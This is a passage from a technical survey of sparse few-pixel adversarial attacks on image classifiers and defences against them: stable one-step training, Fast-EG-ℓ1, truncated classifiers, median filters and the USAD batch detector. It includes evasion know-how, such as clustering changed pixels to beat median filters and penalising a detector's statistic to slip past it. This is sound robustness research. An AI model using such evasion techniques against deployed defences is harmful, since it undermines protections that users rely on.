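| 20 pixels | 11.0 |
| 120 pixels | 26.8 |

A small update to the network can change which set of pixels is most harmful. The next attacked image may then be very different from the last one, which makes the training gradient change abruptly too. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacked image can change much less between updates.

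Zhong and colleagues repair one-step training by smoothing the loss in two ways. The first is a trade-off loss, which combines the loss on the original image with the loss on the attacked one, as TRADES does. The original image doesn't change when the attack jumps to other pixels, so its part of the training signal stays steady. If each loss has a weight of one half, a jump in the gradient on the attacked image has half the effect on the update.

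The second is soft labels. An ordinary label gives the correct class a probability of 1, so the loss keeps falling as that class's logit rises further above the others. With ten classes, a soft label might give the correct class 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 equally among the other nine. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by ln 81 ≈ 4.4, and it rises if the gap grows larger. Training therefore discourages extreme logits, so the network's outputs tend to change less abruptly from one attacked image to another.

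The large gain from TRADES in 20-step training fits this explanation, since TRADES also keeps the original image in the loss. But it doesn't prove that smoothness caused the gain, because TRADES also changes what the network learns to do.

### Making ℓ1 training stable

One-step training can also collapse with an ℓ1 budget. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the usual attack's bias towards sparse changes, since it moves only the K values with the largest gradients, all by the same amount. The usual fix is to run more attack steps, which slows training.

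*Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* introduces Fast-EG-ℓ1, a method that uses Euclidean steps. In each step, every value moves in proportion to its gradient, and a projection then brings the result back into the ℓ1 ball.

Suppose four values have gradients of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and the ℓ1 budget is 1. The usual step with K = 2 changes the first two values by 0.5 each. A Euclidean step of twice the gradient gives (1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2), which has an ℓ1 norm of 2.6. Projecting it onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts about 0.47 from each of the first three values and sets the last to zero, which leaves (0.53, 0.33, 0.13, 0). This change is still fairly sparse, but its sizes vary with the gradients. If the second and third gradients swap places, the usual step changes the third value instead of the second, while the Euclidean step still changes both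 and only swaps 0.33 and 0.13.

Fast-EG-ℓ1 takes a single attack step, needs no extra memory and adds no settings to tune. Jiang and colleagues report that it gave the best and most stable ℓ1 robustness among methods that use similar amounts of computation.

Fast-EG-ℓ1 also does nearly as well as slower ℓ1 training against few-pixel attacks. In Zhong and Liu's comparison, it reached 16.8% accuracy at 20 pixels and 43.2% at 10, while training with ℓ1-APGD reached 16.9% and 45.9%. Its main drawback was lower accuracy on unaltered images, 76.2% instead of 80.7%. Fast-EG-ℓ1 therefore speeds up ℓ1 training but doesn't make it a better substitute for few-pixel training.

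### Dropping the largest terms

A different approach is to build a classifier in which a few input values can't dominate the answer. An ordinary linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and returns the sign of the sum. If input values have no upper or lower limit, changing one of them by a large enough amount can reverse any answer.

Payam Delgosha, Hamed Hassani and Ramtin Pedarsani studied truncation as a defense in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021). A truncated classifier multiplies each input value by its weight, as a linear classifier does, but discards the k largest and k smallest products before adding up the rest, where k is the number of values the attacker may change.

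Suppose k is 1 and the seven products are

0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, −0.2

The ordinary sum is 3.2. Without the largest and smallest products it is 2.5, so both classifiers return the positive class. Suppose the attacker changes one input so that the first product falls from 0.9 to −10. The ordinary sum drops to −7.7, so the ordinary classifier is wrong. The truncated classifier discards −10 as the smallest product and 0.7 as the largest. The remaining products add up to 1.6, so it still returns the positive class.

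No other change to a single value can do more damage. Lowering a product never raises the truncated sum, so the attacker does best by making k products extremely negative. The classifier then discards these and the k largest of the others. The worst-case sum therefore includes every product except the 2k largest, here 0.9 and 0.7. If that sum is still positive, no change to k values can alter the answer. This gives an exact proof of robustness for the image and requires only sorting and adding the products.

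The method can reduce accuracy even on unattacked images, because the discarded products may contain useful evidence. If a class depends on only a few strong features, truncation removes the ones the classifier needs most. The method works best when many values each carry a little evidence.

The 2021 paper proves that truncation combined with filtration is nearly optimal in a simple model. Filtration sets to zero the input values that an attacker can exploit most easily. The model has two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is

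x = yμ + z

where μ is a fixed list of numbers and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The noise in each value has to be independent of the noise in the others. As the number of values grows, the classifier's robust error then approaches the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

Filtration takes a lot of computation. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) replaces it with adversarial training, which chooses the weights of a truncated classifier to minimise its error under attack. This method is also nearly optimal for large inputs in the same model. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) extends the theory beyond Gaussian noise by truncating likelihoods, which measure how strongly each value favours one class. It also finds that the lowest achievable error changes abruptly, in a phase transition, as the attacker's budget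 grows.

These proofs assume an attacker who knows the classifier, because robust error counts every input for which any allowed change causes a mistake. But their assumptions of independent noise and a single list μ for each class don't fit photographs well, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and an object can appear in many positions. The proofs also count single values rather than pixels, so resisting changes to t colour pixels requires k = 3t.

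Truncating each filter of a convolutional network would also be difficult because each filter sums few products. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image sums 27. To resist one changed pixel, it has to discard the three largest and three smallest, which leaves 21. Resisting four changed pixels would leave only three, and five would leave none. An attacker who knows about the truncation can place the changes close together, so resisting them requires sums over larger areas. Randomised ablation, which votes over random selections of pixels, avoids the problem by drawing each selection from the whole image.

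### Filters and restored pixels

Morshed and colleagues list robust training, pixel restoration, input transformations and anomaly detection among the main defences against one-pixel attacks. Restoration and filtering are attractive because they leave the network unchanged. Both rely on attacked pixels usually looking very different from their neighbours.

One simple defence is a median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its 3 × 3 window. Suppose an attacker raises the centre of a window to 1.00 and the other eight values lie between 0.47 and 0.53. The median is still about 0.50, so the filter removes the attacker's change. It also removes fine detail, which can reduce accuracy on small images.

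An attacker who knows about the filter can control the median of a window by changing five of its nine values. By changing 20 pixels in a 4 × 5 block, the attacker controls 16 pixels of the filtered image, all but the four corners of the block. The same filter almost completely removes 20 changed pixels that are scattered far apart. A test with only scattered pixels could therefore overstate how well the filter defends against an attacker who knows about it.

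Restoration preserves more detail by replacing only suspicious pixels, such as those that differ from the median of their neighbours by more than a set threshold. An attacker who knows about the defence has to keep each change below the threshold or group the changed pixels so that they look normal beside each other. Heshmati and colleagues found that restricting the size of the changes made the attack harder. The defence changes the threat model but does not eliminate the attack.

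A fair test of either defence runs the attack on the filter and the network together. Creating altered images for the bare network and filtering them afterwards measures only how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. Sparse-RS is convenient here because it needs only the final scores, so misleading gradients from the filter don't affect it. The test should also include patches, because a patch can change most of the pixels in a local filter's window.

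### A detector for batches of images

Some detectors check groups of images for attacks. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set known to be clean. It looks for two differences in their features, the numbers the network computes just before the class scores.

The first is how widely the features spread. For each set of images, the detector computes

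V = average of k(f(x), f(x)) − average of k(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the feature list of an image, x′ is a different image from the same set, and k measures similarity. With the Gaussian similarity used here, k is 1 for identical lists and approaches 0 as they move apart. V is therefore small if the features form a tight cluster and larger if they spread out. The statistic, called the variance discrepancy, is the squared difference between V for the reference set and V for the incoming batch.

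The second difference is how the features respond to noise. The detector adds random noise to each image several times, records how the image's features vary together, and compares these patterns between the two sets. Attacked images often lie near a decision boundary, so their features should be less stable.

USAD combines both statistics and sets its alarm threshold with a permutation test. It repeatedly shuffles the reference and incoming images into two new groups and recomputes the combined statistic. It raises an alarm if the original value is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, so at most about 5% of clean batches cause a false alarm.

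Against Sparse-PGD on CIFAR-10, with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels, USAD and the variance discrepancy alone both detected essentially every attacked batch. In the main experiments, a batch typically contained 50 images, all of them attacked. This is a much easier task than finding one altered image among many clean ones. When Zhou and colleagues mixed clean images with images altered by an ℓ∞ attack of 4/255, detection fell as the attacked share shrank:

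| Attacked images in a batch of 50 | USAD | Variance discrepancy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 90.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 77.8% |
| 0 (false alarms) | 3.8% | 6.0% |

The detector therefore works best against an attack that affects many images in a row, such as a sticker in front of a camera. It offers little protection when someone alters a single hospital scan. An alarm doesn't identify the attacked images or correct their labels, and a harmless change in the incoming images, such as different lighting, can also trigger it.

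Zhou and colleagues did test an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker uses PGD to raise the classification loss while keeping the detector's statistic low. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and every image in the batch attacked, the detection rates were:

| Images in batch | USAD, ordinary PGD | USAD, informed attacker | Variance discrepancy, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
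| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |

The combined detector works well when it is given at least 20 attacked images, but the variance discrepancy loses most of its power in small batches. Sparse attacks would therefore be harder to detect in small batches if the detector relies mainly on this statistic to catch them, as it did in the related ℓ1 tests. At an ℓ1 budget of 10, the variance discrepancy detected 97.7% of batches, while the noise-based statistic detected 23.1%.

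Results for an informed ℓ∞ attacker don't carry over to a few-pixel attacker, or vice versa, because the former has to hide thousands of small changes while the latter can choose among many positions and colours. The corresponding sparse test would add the detector's statistic to Sparse-PGD's loss as a penalty, or have Sparse-RS accept an exchange only if it lowers the margin without raising the statistic.
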